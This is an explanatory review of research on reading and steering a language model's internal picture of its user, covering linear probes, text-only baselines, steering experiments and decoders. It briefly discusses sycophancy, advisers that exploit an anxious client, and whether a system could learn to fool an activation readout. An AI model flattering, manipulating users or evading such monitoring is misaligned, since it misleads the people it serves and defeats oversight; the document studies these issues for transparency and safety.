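# Reading a language model's internal picture of its user to detect tailored influence

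## What a user model is and why one would inspect it

A language model that chats with people infers things about them, such as their age, education or wealth, and its answers can change with what it infers. Researchers call this internal picture of the person a "user model". Since about 2023, they have learned to read parts of it from the network as it runs and, in some cases, to alter it.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta, about transportation to Hawaii, and it suggested both direct and connecting flights. When they altered the model's internal state to represent the user as having low socioeconomic status, it replied that no direct flights were available.

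A passenger's income does not affect whether an airline flies direct to Hawaii. But a person who got the second answer would have little reason to suspect it, since she would never see the first. The researchers set the assumption by hand, so the case shows that such an assumption can change an answer, but not how often ordinary users trigger it.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

To see what "internal state" means here, it helps to follow a message through the network. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In LLaMa2Chat-13B each list has 5,120 entries. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the lists, computes something from them and adds its result back in. For a single token this amounts to

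$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l,\ \text{lists of earlier tokens})$$

where $x_l$ is the token's list as it enters layer $l$ and $F_l$ is whatever that layer computes. The layers keep adding to a running total, and this running total is the residual stream. Because $F_l$ also draws on earlier tokens, the list belonging to the last word of a question can carry information from a remark ten messages back. After the final layer the model converts the last list into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and begins again.

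Activations are the numbers the network computes while producing its output. They depend on the conversation, unlike the weights, which training fixes and which are the same for every user. Anything the network infers about a particular user while answering must therefore be in the activations.

Saying that activations "represent" the user's age can mean two things. In the weak sense, a simple formula applied to the 5,120 numbers predicts the user's age group better than guessing would. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. Success doesn't show that the network uses the information, because the words of the conversation went into those numbers. If the user has mentioned her grandchildren, a powerful enough classifier will find her age there even if the network ignores it. In the stronger sense, the network uses the information, so changing it changes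 the output. The Hawaii experiment is evidence of the stronger sense. It is safest to say "encodes" for the weak claim, and "uses" only where someone has changed the information and observed the effect on the output.

Papers in this field often say that a model "believes" its user is a woman. The word is shorthand for an internal state that represents the user as a woman, and it need not imply anything about understanding.

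### Profiles, self-reports and the truth

A user model is a language model's internal representation of the person it is talking to, whether or not that representation is accurate. Three other things are easily mistaken for it.

The user model in a network's activations is different from the profile or memory file that a product keeps. Many assistants store notes about a customer between sessions. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) uses the similar term "hidden user model" for what an agent maintains from retained information and draws on to assemble a state suited to each new request. This hidden user model is a record that outlives the conversation. A stored note affects the answer when the system includes it in the network's input, where it helps shape the activations. A chatbot without a memory feature can still form a user model from the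 current messages, and deleting a memory file does not prevent the next conversation from producing a new one.

Asking a model about its user does not reliably reveal what it has inferred. When Chen and colleagues asked LLaMa2Chat-13B for the user's gender, its reply was a refusal to guess in 88% of conversations. When the question was written in the user's voice, the model gave the right gender only 10% of the time. It was right 86% of the time when the researchers began its reply with words like "I think the gender of this user is", and a probe on its activations was right 94% of the time. In one conversation that they traced layer by layer, the middle layers pointed to the correct gender and the last two layers replaced it with a refusal.

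The opposite failure also happens. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 language models 212 questions with no demographic hints and told them to work out who was asking. For a question about what to know before going on a cruise, one model answered that the author was female, white, well off, urban and highly educated, and gave a reason for each. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 made a guess almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always abstained. *DAIQ* interprets the guesses as stereotyped defaults, since the questions held no evidence about the asker. A guess that a model makes when told to may play no part when it is simply answering the question about cruises. GPT-5 may also represent these traits in its activations even though it abstains.

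Asking a model about its user and reading its internal picture of them can overlap. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) obtains a model's beliefs about its user by posing multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options, and averaging the probabilities the model gives to each option letter. This avoids refusals and hedging because it doesn't use the model's written reply. But the measurement still starts from a question about the user that the user never asked.

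Finally, a user model can be confused with the truth about the user. Holmov and colleagues point out that a model's belief about its user has no external answer key, because what matters is who the model takes the user to be. Chen and colleagues ran into this when 19 people tried their system. After six turns of dialogue, the reading matched the participants' own account of their age, gender and education 78% of the time. In one mismatch, the system registered a man as female and kept suggesting dresses to him. That reading would count as a failure if graded only against his real traits, but it correctly described the model's belief about him and explained the suggestions.

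### From a conjecture to evidence

Harvard researchers Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) proposed the idea in its present form in *The System Model and the User Model*. They began with what they call the world model hypothesis, that a network trained on a task as basic as completing sequences may develop interpretable representations of whatever the sequences are about. Their evidence included earlier work with several colleagues, in which they found a representation of the board inside a network trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello. By the same reasoning, a network trained on many conversations might come to represent the people in them.

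Their main example was in Portuguese, in which a speaker usually has to choose a gender for the person addressed. In one dialogue, ChatGPT used masculine forms, even while helping the user choose clothes for a formal event. When she mentioned that she was thinking of wearing a dress, it switched to feminine forms. Viégas and Wattenberg guessed that an internal "gender" feature had flipped, and that the same thing happens in English, where the grammar doesn't show it. They acknowledged that this proved little, because any text predictor with a long enough memory might make the same switch from word statistics alone. They also said they had not found specific evidence of a user model in any large system.

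There was still reason to expect a language model to form a user model. Training rewards it for predicting the next word, and a person's writing is easier to predict with some idea of who they are.

Later in 2023, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues) measured how much a model can work out about a stranger from ordinary text. The study collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles, labelled the profiles by hand for eight attributes, and asked nine language models to guess those attributes from the comments. In one example, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. Overall, GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. Larger models did better, with Llama 2's accuracy rising from 51% at 7 billion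 parameters to 66% at 70 billion. After a commercial tool had removed every place name it could detect, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

The labels came from the researchers' own reading of the profiles, so "right" here partly means "in agreement with a careful human reader".

Those models are now old. More recent work uses chat logs, which are closer to how people use an assistant. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on conversation histories with everything users had explicitly disclosed about themselves removed. The scores below are weighted F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither.

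| Trait | Always guessing the commonest group | Conventional classifier (XGBoost) | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The language model predicted users' countries far better than the conventional classifier did, and it typically needed no more than the first 5% of a user's messages. It barely beat the classifier at predicting age, which typically took 70% of the message history. It was disproportionately wrong about people who do not fit the stereotype, such as women in technical roles and older technology users.

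In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model's first guess at demographic and socioeconomic attributes was right 80.4% of the time across 240 synthetic conversations. This is weaker evidence of inference than it seems, because people tend to state such facts outright when they come up at all.

In all of these studies, researchers told the model to profile the writer. The results show that language models can infer a good deal about a writer from ordinary text, but not that a chatbot does so while answering a question about flights. Testing that requires examining the model's activations during an ordinary reply, or changing them and seeing whether the reply changes.

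### The proposal to put it on display

Viégas and Wattenberg proposed a panel beside the conversation that would show users, in real time, how the network represents them (the "user model") and how it represents itself (the "system model"), for instance whether it is currently producing fact or fiction. Cars have gas gauges and ovens have thermometers, they observed, and a chatbot is more complicated than either. If you are 53 and live in London, they wrote, you would want to know that you were getting fashion advice meant for a teenager in Cleveland.

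They thought the user model could also include judgments of the user, not just facts of that sort. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had recently told someone "You have not been a good user", and they conjectured that an internal judgment of that person prompted the remark. They thought a negative judgment might deserve its own warning light. They also saw that a display could do harm. A programmer may not enjoy seeing an estimate of her skill, and a malicious user could watch the display while pushing the system toward bad behaviour.

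They also argue that a readout has a use beyond convenience. If a system ended up working against its user, the readout would give the user information about the system that the system itself might not easily be able to use. They leave open whether a system could learn to fool the readout.

By the time Viégas and Wattenberg restated the idea in *Dashboards for AI* (2025), researchers had located some internal representations and used them to control a model's output in predictable ways. Some of that work, including the prototype behind the Hawaii example, came from Viégas and Wattenberg's own laboratory.

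### Why inspect an adviser

The case for inspection is strongest when people consult an AI system to help them form a judgement. Suppose a man asks whether to put his savings into an annuity and gets a calm, reassuring argument in favour. The reassurance might reflect the merits of annuities, or it might be there because the model represents him as anxious and easily soothed. The wording could be identical in both cases. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) makes a similar point about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of accuracy. A classifier given only the reply may be unable to detect that the model gave way to the user's bias, because the reply may contain no sign of it. The paper's example is hypothetical, so it gives a reason to inspect the model's internals but doesn't show that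 inspection would work.

To tailor an argument to someone, an adviser needs some picture of that person. If the adviser is a language model, the picture has to form in its activations, and parts of it may be readable. The person can't see the tailoring in the text, because they see only the version written for them and a well-tailored argument looks much like a good one. Reading the activations while the model writes could reveal assumptions about the person that the text leaves out.

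Anyone who tries this has to answer three questions in order, and a yes to one of them leaves the next one open.

1. **Is the trait encoded?** Can the inspector recover "anxious" from the activations, and do so better than by reading the man's messages? If not, there is no finding about the model to discuss.
2. **Does the trait shape the answer?** A network may encode a user's age and give everybody the same tax deadline. To find out, the inspector has to hold the question fixed, change what the model assumes about the user, and compare the answers.
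3. **Is the shaping improper?** An adviser that notices a client's anxiety and explains the risks more slowly has adapted to him, and he would probably thank it. One that notices the same anxiety and leaves out the surrender charges has exploited him. Both would pass the first two tests in the same way, so the inspector also needs a standard for what the question called for and what the client would accept if he knew.

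## Reading and steering demographic traits with linear probes

Inspectors usually start with a linear probe to check whether a chat model encodes a user's age or gender. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand, and doing it once makes it easier to see what we can conclude from a high score.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability:

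$$p = \sigma(\langle x, \theta \rangle), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations for one token at one layer, $\theta$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $\langle x, \theta \rangle$ is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The function $\sigma$ maps this sum to a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a large positive sum gives almost 1, and a large negative sum gives almost 0.

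Suppose a network had three activations per token instead of 5,120, and a probe for "older adult" had the weights $\theta = (0.8,\ 0.3,\ -1.0)$. For a conversation with $x = (2,\ -1,\ 0.5)$ the sum is

$$(2)(0.8) + (-1)(0.3) + (0.5)(-1.0) = 0.8$$

and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69. The probe puts the chance that this user is an older adult at 69%.

To find the weights, a researcher collects conversations with users whose ages she knows and records the language model's activations. An algorithm then adjusts $\theta$, leaving the language model unchanged, until the probabilities fit the age labels as closely as possible. She tests the probe on conversations that weren't used to train it.

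A weighted sum can't do much computation, so if it recovers a user's age, the network must already represent the age, or something closely correlated with it, in a form that a sum can extract. Most of the difficulty arises because the sum may be recovering the correlate instead of the age itself.

### Four traits in one chat model

Chen and colleagues needed thousands of conversations with labelled users to train probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B. They found no suitable set of real conversations, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat generate synthetic ones. They named a trait in each prompt and asked for a conversation between an assistant and a user who had it. The resulting 13,900 conversations averaged 7.5 turns.

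The researchers split age into four classes (child, adolescent, adult, older adult), gender into two, and education and socioeconomic status into three each. They had planned a non-binary class but dropped it, partly because the generated conversations conflated gender identity with sexual orientation. To check the labels, they had GPT-4 guess the traits from the finished text. Its guesses matched the assigned labels in 88% of the age conversations, 93% of the gender ones and 95% of the socioeconomic ones.

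They then trained two kinds of probe, which differ only in where they take the activations from.

To use a reading probe, the researchers add the start of a chatbot reply, "I think the [attribute] of this user is", to the conversation and take the activations at the last word. Since that word is the same in every conversation, any differences between users in these activations must come from earlier tokens. A control probe uses the activations at the end of the user's last message, with nothing added. The network starts from these activations when it answers the user's request.

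The control probe is more relevant to studying ordinary replies, because the added sentence prompts the network to infer the trait, which it might not have done otherwise.

At their best layers, the reading probes were right on 94% to 98% of held-out conversations, and the control probes on 91% to 96%. Accuracy generally rose with depth, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. This is weak evidence, because a probe that relied only on telltale words would also do better at deeper layers. The last token's list of numbers starts with almost no information about earlier messages, and the layers add it gradually.

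The probes learn to predict the trait that the prompt assigned to an imaginary user. The researchers treat this assigned trait as a stand-in for the one LLaMa2Chat-13B inferred.

### How much the words give away

Chen and colleagues prompted the models that wrote the conversations to make the user's trait show. One prompt included the instruction "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." If the trait is that visible in the text, a program that only counts words might detect it too.

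Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran that comparison using a text-only baseline, which is the accuracy of a classifier given the words of the conversation but none of the model's activations. Garg reduced each conversation to counts of single words, adjacent word pairs and runs of two to four characters, gave less weight to those that appear in many conversations, and trained simple classifiers on these weighted counts. The table compares their accuracy with that of the published probes. "Guessing" means always choosing the most common class.

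| Trait | Guessing | Reading probe | Control probe | Text only, whole conversation | Text only, user's turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe's accuracy is within the 95% confidence interval of the whole-conversation baseline, and every control probe's accuracy is below the baseline. The reading probes beat the baseline by at most two points, for gender, which is about ten of the 480 conversations in that validation set.

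The user's turns alone are enough to predict the traits, so the cues lie in what the role-played users write. Some of these cues also seem to come from the style of the model that wrote the turns. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's, accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. Garg doesn't report the activation probes' accuracy on that split, so we can't tell whether it would have fallen less.

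It may seem odd to ask a probe to beat the text. The network computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain anything about this particular user that the text lacks. But the network also brings knowledge from its training. A word counter that has never met the phrase "hook turn" can't connect it with Melbourne, while a language model may. A probe that clearly beats the text-only baseline is evidence that the network has added something of this kind. Garg expresses the margin as a share of the room left for improvement:

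$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{text-only score}}{1 - \text{text-only score}}$$

Some well-known probes pass this test. Researchers had earlier reported that Llama-2's activations encode where named places lie on a world map. Predicting location from the spelling of the name alone scores 0.61, where 1 is perfect prediction. The published probes score 0.88 and 0.91, which gives $U$ values of 0.70 and 0.77. For user traits, the text-only score leaves almost no room for improvement, so $U$ swings between small positive and large negative values that mean little.

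So the published accuracies cannot establish that LLaMa2Chat-13B has a user model, though Garg points out that they don't show it lacks one either.

Another safeguard, the control task (unrelated to control probes), tests how much the probe can learn on its own. Garg cites Hewitt and Liang (2019) for the worry that a sufficiently powerful probe can learn the task itself. A researcher replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones, such as a coin flip for every distinct word, and trains the same probe again. If it does nearly as well on the arbitrary labels, it is memorising, and its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the network. This is probably the smaller worry here, because linear probes are weak learners and Chen and colleagues scored theirs on held-out conversations. A probe could pass a control task even if its whole score came from the user's wording.

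Chen and colleagues also tested their gender probes on text by real people. For each of 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known, they pasted five comments into a user message and ran the probes without retraining. The reading probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and the control probe only 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50. This is better evidence than the role-played conversations because the comments were not written for the study, but the test had no text-only baseline. Holmov and colleagues have since found that probes trained on cues of this sort can fail on natural conversations.

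### Steering

A probe's weights also define a direction in the space of activations, and a researcher can push the network along it. This is steering:

$$x' = x + Nv$$

where $v$ is the direction and $N$ sets how hard to push. Take the three-number example again and use the probe's own weights as $v$, with $N = 2$. The activations become $(3.6,\ -0.4,\ -1.5)$, the sum rises from 0.8 to 4.26, and the probe's estimate that the user is an older adult goes from 69% to almost 99%. The user's messages haven't changed. If the reply changes, the altered activations caused it.

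For each trait, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two replies to each question, steered towards contrasting users. They applied the steering in layers 20 to 29 with $N = 8$, at every token until the reply was complete. They then gave GPT-4 both replies in random order and asked which was more targeted to, for example, a female user, without allowing a tie.

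| Trait | Contrasting users | Success, control probes | Success, reading probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Older adult, adolescent | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Gender | Female, male | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Education | College, some schooling | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Socioeconomic status | High, low | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The judge would score 0.50 by guessing. It would also score about 0.50 if the push merely garbled the output, because garbled text doesn't look more suited to a woman than to a man. So the directions carry information specific to the trait.

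The control probes read traits slightly less accurately than the reading probes but steer the model better. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because they trained the control probes on the network while it was in the middle of many different tasks, rather than only while it named a trait. When steered towards high status with a reading probe, the model recommended luxury cars but kept its usual greeting. With a control probe, it opened with "Good day to you, sir/madam!" The best direction for reading a trait is therefore not always the best for changing behaviour, and an inspector who needs to do both may need two probes.

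GPT-4 judged only which user a reply seemed aimed at, not whether the reply was good. The question about getting to Hawaii, from a user who lives in Los Angeles, was one of the 30 socioeconomic questions. The reply that denied there were direct flights would count as a success if it seemed better suited to a poorer traveller. On a biology question, the reply for a user with little schooling compared DNA to "a special book", which is a fair simplification, but it also said that a new cell makes a copy of itself called a protein, which is false. That reply still counted towards the success rate of 1.00 for education.

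The steering result holds despite Garg's criticism. A word counter can match the probe's accuracy, but it can't be used to make LLaMa2Chat-13B withhold a flight. Something in the activations correlates with the trait and affects the model's replies.

The direction's meaning is less clear. It might stand for "this user is poor" or for "this conversation is about saving money", and pushing along it would produce thrifty advice in either case. The researchers also chose questions whose answers were likely to depend on the trait and compared opposite extremes, so the success rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. They did find that the prices of recommended cars and New York apartments rose as they pushed harder towards high status, which fits a network that uses the direction as a continuous scale.

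### Stated traits and stereotyped hints

People rarely tell a chatbot their age or race, but a model may infer a user's background from implicit cues and tailor its response to that inference. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) calls this implicit personalization. Evidence of the tailoring is much easier to find than evidence of the inference.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, object that role-played conversations convey the user's trait mostly through the stereotypes of the model that wrote them, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of stereotypes. They instead built 14,000 conversations from templates. In some, the user opens by stating a trait ("Hello I am a 16-year-old"), and in others the user just says hello. Over the next six rounds, the user asks for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies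 or character traits that are either neutral, like bread, or stereotypically tied to a group, like miso soup.

They trained their probes only on the opening lines, with an extra "no information" class for openings that reveal nothing, and then applied them to the later rounds. This largely answers Garg's objection, although the work came before it. A word counter trained on lines like "I am Asian" has no basis for connecting miso soup with any group, so if the probe makes that connection, the connection comes from the network.

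After conversations full of stereotypically Asian items, in which the user never stated their ethnicity, the probe on Gemma 2 9B labelled the user Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 24.6% and zero. When asked directly about the user's traits, the three models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of cases, but their responses to indirect requests sometimes reflected the stereotype. For example, when a user who had talked about stereotypically Asian items asked for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

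Sometimes the hints outweighed the user's own statement. This happened with Gemma when users introduced themselves as white or non-binary and then discussed items associated with another group, and when users had stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. In these conversations, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group 24% to 39%. Llama was less affected, but its probe still predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

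The probes were unreliable in neutral conversations, where the right answer was "no information". The age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child", and Gemma's probes for other traits became more erratic as the conversation went on. An inspector relying on these probes would raise false alarms about users who had revealed nothing about themselves.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to correct the models by steering. When they steered towards the group the user had stated, that group became the model's most likely completion in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. When they steered too strongly, the model replied with only the group's name. Steering towards "no information" for users who had stated nothing mostly failed, and the answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. A probe's "no information" direction is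 therefore not a reliable way to get a neutral answer to compare with a tailored one.

The choice of cue can also change a study's conclusions. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six common ways of conveying a user's group, including names and explicit statements, across seven models and four writing and advice tasks. The cues mostly produced similar responses, but the differences were large enough to change findings about which groups a model treats differently. The study compared only the models' responses, not their activations. But a steering vector is another way of conveying a group to a model, so choosing it over other cues can probably change a study's conclusions too.

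### From the hint to the answer

Chen and colleagues changed the activations by hand. Learning what happens in an ordinary reply requires tracing a natural hint about the user through the activations to the answer. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) does this for film recommendations in five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

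GPT-4o wrote matched pairs of conversations. One conversation in each pair contained hints at a demographic group, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang "no cap" or a question about playground games, and the other had neutral filler in the same places. Both ended with the same request for five films. There were 50 pairs for each of nine groups.

For each pair the researchers measured how far the hints had moved the activations at the last token of the request:

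$$s = \frac{\lVert A_{\text{hinted}} - A_{\text{neutral}} \rVert}{\lVert A_{\text{request alone}} \rVert}$$

They averaged this over the layers that most affected the output, which they found by activation patching (copying activations from one run into another and watching for changes). They also measured how much the films changed, using the difference between the plot summaries and the share of films that GPT-4o tagged as associated with the hinted group.

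Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations in all five models, while hints that the user was white changed them in none. When the films changed, the activations had usually moved in proportion. For Black-user hints, the correlation between $s$ and the share of tagged films ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across models. The highest correlation in the study, 0.87, was between $s$ and the difference in plots for Llama-3-8B with Asian-user hints. For white-user hints, the correlation never exceeded 0.34.

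A correlation of this kind is partly to be expected, since the activations produce the films. And $s$ records only how far the activations moved, not what the movement represents. The stronger evidence comes from an intervention. Yan and colleagues averaged the movement for each trait into a single direction $v$ of length 1 and reduced the activations along it:

$$h' = h - \alpha\, \langle h, v \rangle\, v$$

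With $\alpha = 1$, this removes exactly the component along $v$. In Qwen3-8B, using $\alpha = 5$ reduced the share of films tagged for race by 0.128 when the conversation also hinted at age, or a little over half a film in a list of five. Using a random direction instead changed the share by 0.001. Instructing the model to ignore demographics generally had a smaller effect, and in Mistral-7B it sometimes pushed the recommendations further towards the hint.

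At $\alpha = 5$, however, the component along $v$ is multiplied by minus four, which reverses and strengthens the signal instead of removing it. The experiment shows that the direction affects which films are listed, but it is weaker evidence that removing the hint's natural contribution would restore the neutral list.

Real users give several demographic hints at once, and these combine differently inside the network than in its output. When a conversation hinted at both race and gender, the shift in Llama-3-8B's activations was roughly 0.84 times the shift from race alone plus 0.80 times the shift from gender alone. The change in the films was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate changes, depending on the model, so the effect on the answer does not necessarily grow in proportion to the probe reading.

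The traits also can't always be suppressed separately. In Mistral-7B, suppressing gender lowered the share of gender-tagged films by 0.169 without changing the share of race-tagged films. In Qwen3-8B, the race-tagged and age-tagged shares fell together. The intervention significantly reduced the targeted content in seven of 18 combinations of model and trait, and the other trait's content remained stable in only three of those seven.

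This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that a trait shapes an ordinary answer. But someone who mentions Kwanzaa may get films about Black families because the network represents her as Black, or because the conversation has turned to Black culture, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two. They claim that the hint affects the activations, which in turn affect the films recommended, but they don't claim that the model first infers who the user is. The same doubt applies to the miso soup example. The difference may not matter much to the person receiving the recommendations, but an inspector who reports that the model "took her to be Black" goes beyond the evidence.

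### When the user changes

A user model should change as evidence comes in. An informal project, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, tested this in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, by switching users partway through a conversation. The first two messages came from a user in one age group and the next three from a user in another. In one example, a child asks about a teddy bear who might be a pirate, and the next message asks for a memo on third-quarter deadlines. The user announced the handover in 48 conversations, and in another 48 the new user began typing without any announcement.

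A probe on layer 20 detected the new age group almost at once when the user had announced the change, and within two turns on average when the user had not. It detected switches to an adolescent immediately in every conversation. This may reflect the probe as much as the model, because in one switch from child to adult the reading passed through "adolescent", so the probe may default to that category when the evidence is mixed. The project trained its probes on role-played conversations full of age cues and had no text-only baseline, such as a word counter run on the newest message, which would also have picked up the memo.

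A probe's reading of a trait should stay stable when the user's trait hasn't changed. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' conversations, the user stated a trait and then talked about neutral topics. After six rounds, Llama's probes still recovered the trait more than 90% of the time, but OLMo 2 7B's accuracy for age had dropped to 67%. Either OLMo no longer reliably represented the user's age or the probe no longer fit its activations, and the accuracy figure alone doesn't distinguish the two.

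In the informal project, the researcher also asked Llama-3.2-3B to state the user's age group. It mostly answered "child", regardless of the user. Steering towards the correct group improved its answers, which the researcher describes as unlocking latent knowledge. But the researcher had to know the correct group to choose the direction, so steering may have supplied the answer. Steering had little effect on the model's advice. When steered towards "child" and asked about managing money, the model still recommended paying off high-interest debt first.

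## Decoders that put a model's assumptions about its user into words

A linear probe detects only the trait it was trained to detect. A probe for age may show that the model represents its user as an adolescent, but not that it represents him as a recent widower or as someone who won't check its arithmetic. An inspector looking for tailored influence rarely knows beforehand which trait matters. Her probes for age, gender, education and income can all be accurate and still not help her if the model's argument exploits the user's loneliness.

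A decoder is a second language model that takes in the activations of the model under study (the subject model) and describes them in words or answers questions about them. An inspector could ask it what the subject model assumes about a client's family without first training anything on families.

### Teaching one model to read another

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) defined *LatentQA*, the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. They objected that probes are limited in what they can capture because they usually output a single number or token. Their decoder is a language model fine-tuned on activations paired with questions and answers.

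Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, applied the method to user traits at the research organisation Transluce. Their decoder works like this:

1. The subject model processes a conversation, and software saves the activations for the user's message.
2. The decoder, which starts as a copy of the subject model, receives a row of question marks, one for each saved token, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"
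3. Software overwrites the activations at the question marks with the saved ones.
4. The decoder writes an answer. During training, an algorithm adjusts a small set of added weights to make the right answer more probable.

The decoder never receives the words of the conversation, only the numbers that the subject model computed from them.

Step 4 requires a right answer, but nobody can work one out by reading several thousand numbers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes the general solution, which is to use a procedure outside the decoder to find the answers for many examples, then train the decoder to reproduce them. The decoder also learns any errors the procedure makes. For user traits, using the user's real age or gender as the answer gives the wrong label whenever the subject model is mistaken about the user.

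### Revealed beliefs

Choi and colleagues took their labels from the subject model's behaviour. Suppose someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. If the model quotes the rate for the euro, it has assumed that the user is in France, or at least in the eurozone. The researchers call an assumption shown by the model's behaviour a revealed belief.

To measure one, they add a question whose answer depends on the trait, such as where to renew a driver's licence, and have the subject model reply. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, then reads the conversation and picks the value that the assistant seems to have assumed, with "none of the above" as an option. They repeat this over $N$ replies and $m$ orderings of the options, and average the judge's probabilities:

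$$p(a) = \frac{1}{Nm} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{\text{judge}}(a \mid \text{reply } i,\ \text{ordering } j)$$

The value with the highest average is the revealed belief.

For training, they built SynthSys, a dataset that covers 80 categories of user attribute with 3 to 20 values each. In each example, a system prompt (text a developer places before a conversation) reveals a user attribute, for instance that the user exercises a few times a month. The user then asks a question whose answer depends on that attribute, such as how many calories to eat per day.

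They kept an example only if the subject model's revealed belief matched the trait in the system prompt and the system prompt had raised that trait's probability by more than 0.01. The second condition removes examples where the model would have assumed the trait anyway, as it tends to assume that users are American. This left 78,964 of 399,232 examples for Llama-3.1-8B and 109,514 of 421,632 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

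The filter removed about three-quarters or more of the examples. Some were poorly written, and in others the trait was the model's default. But the removals also suggest that a user's trait can be present in the prompt without a judge being able to detect it in the model's answer.

SynthSys partly answers the objection that a probe may only be detecting telltale words. Garg points out that a proper test for a user model needs data in which the wording doesn't give the attribute away. In SynthSys, the decoder reads activations only from the user's message, and a question about calories doesn't reveal how often the person exercises. That information must have passed from the system prompt into those activations. But the system prompt supplied the trait, often outright, so the data are mostly evidence that the network carries a trait forward, and much weaker evidence that it can infer one from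 hints.

### How well the decoder reads

Choi and colleagues required a decoder's answer to match the subject model's revealed belief, which they call consistency. They also required what they call control, meaning that if someone alters the activations until the decoder gives a different answer, the subject model's behaviour should change to match.

The most realistic test of consistency used PRISM, a collection of real conversations between chatbots and people who also filled in a survey about themselves. The decoder for Llama-3.1-8B matched users' stated gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time.

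These results are modest. If a sample has equal numbers of men and women, always answering "female" scores 50%. The decoder scored five points higher than simply asking the model, and it contradicted the model's behaviour in more than a quarter of the conversations. The researchers also made the second comparison easier by keeping only conversations in which two follow-up requests revealed the same gender. A decoder this accurate could support a claim about thousands of conversations, but it could not establish what an adviser had assumed about a particular client.

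The gap between 73% and 61% suggests that the decoder tracks what the model assumes about the user and not simply who the user is. A linear probe trained on users' stated gender predicted the revealed belief less well than the decoder did, although the probe had learned from a different kind of label. But the gap could also arise because the decoder starts as a copy of the subject model and so shares its stereotypes. If the activations indicate only that the conversation is about credit card debt, the decoder may guess the user's gender from that topic. Its guess would tend to agree with the subject model's even if the subject model had formed no view before the follow-up request.

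The choice of follow-up request also affects the result. When the researchers asked Llama to write a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female, regardless of the earlier conversation. They eventually found two requests that worked for gender in the 8-billion-parameter model, one for a Wikipedia-style infobox about the user and one for an obituary, but none that worked for the larger model or for other traits. The 73% therefore covers only gender in the smaller model, and the revealed belief behind it comes from requests that those users never made.

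For Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers could check answers only against stated gender. The decoder scored 47%, against 26% for asking the model an open-ended question and 6% for a multiple-choice one. They suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable. That may be right, but always naming one gender would score 50% in an evenly split sample, so the decoder's 47% is no better than that.

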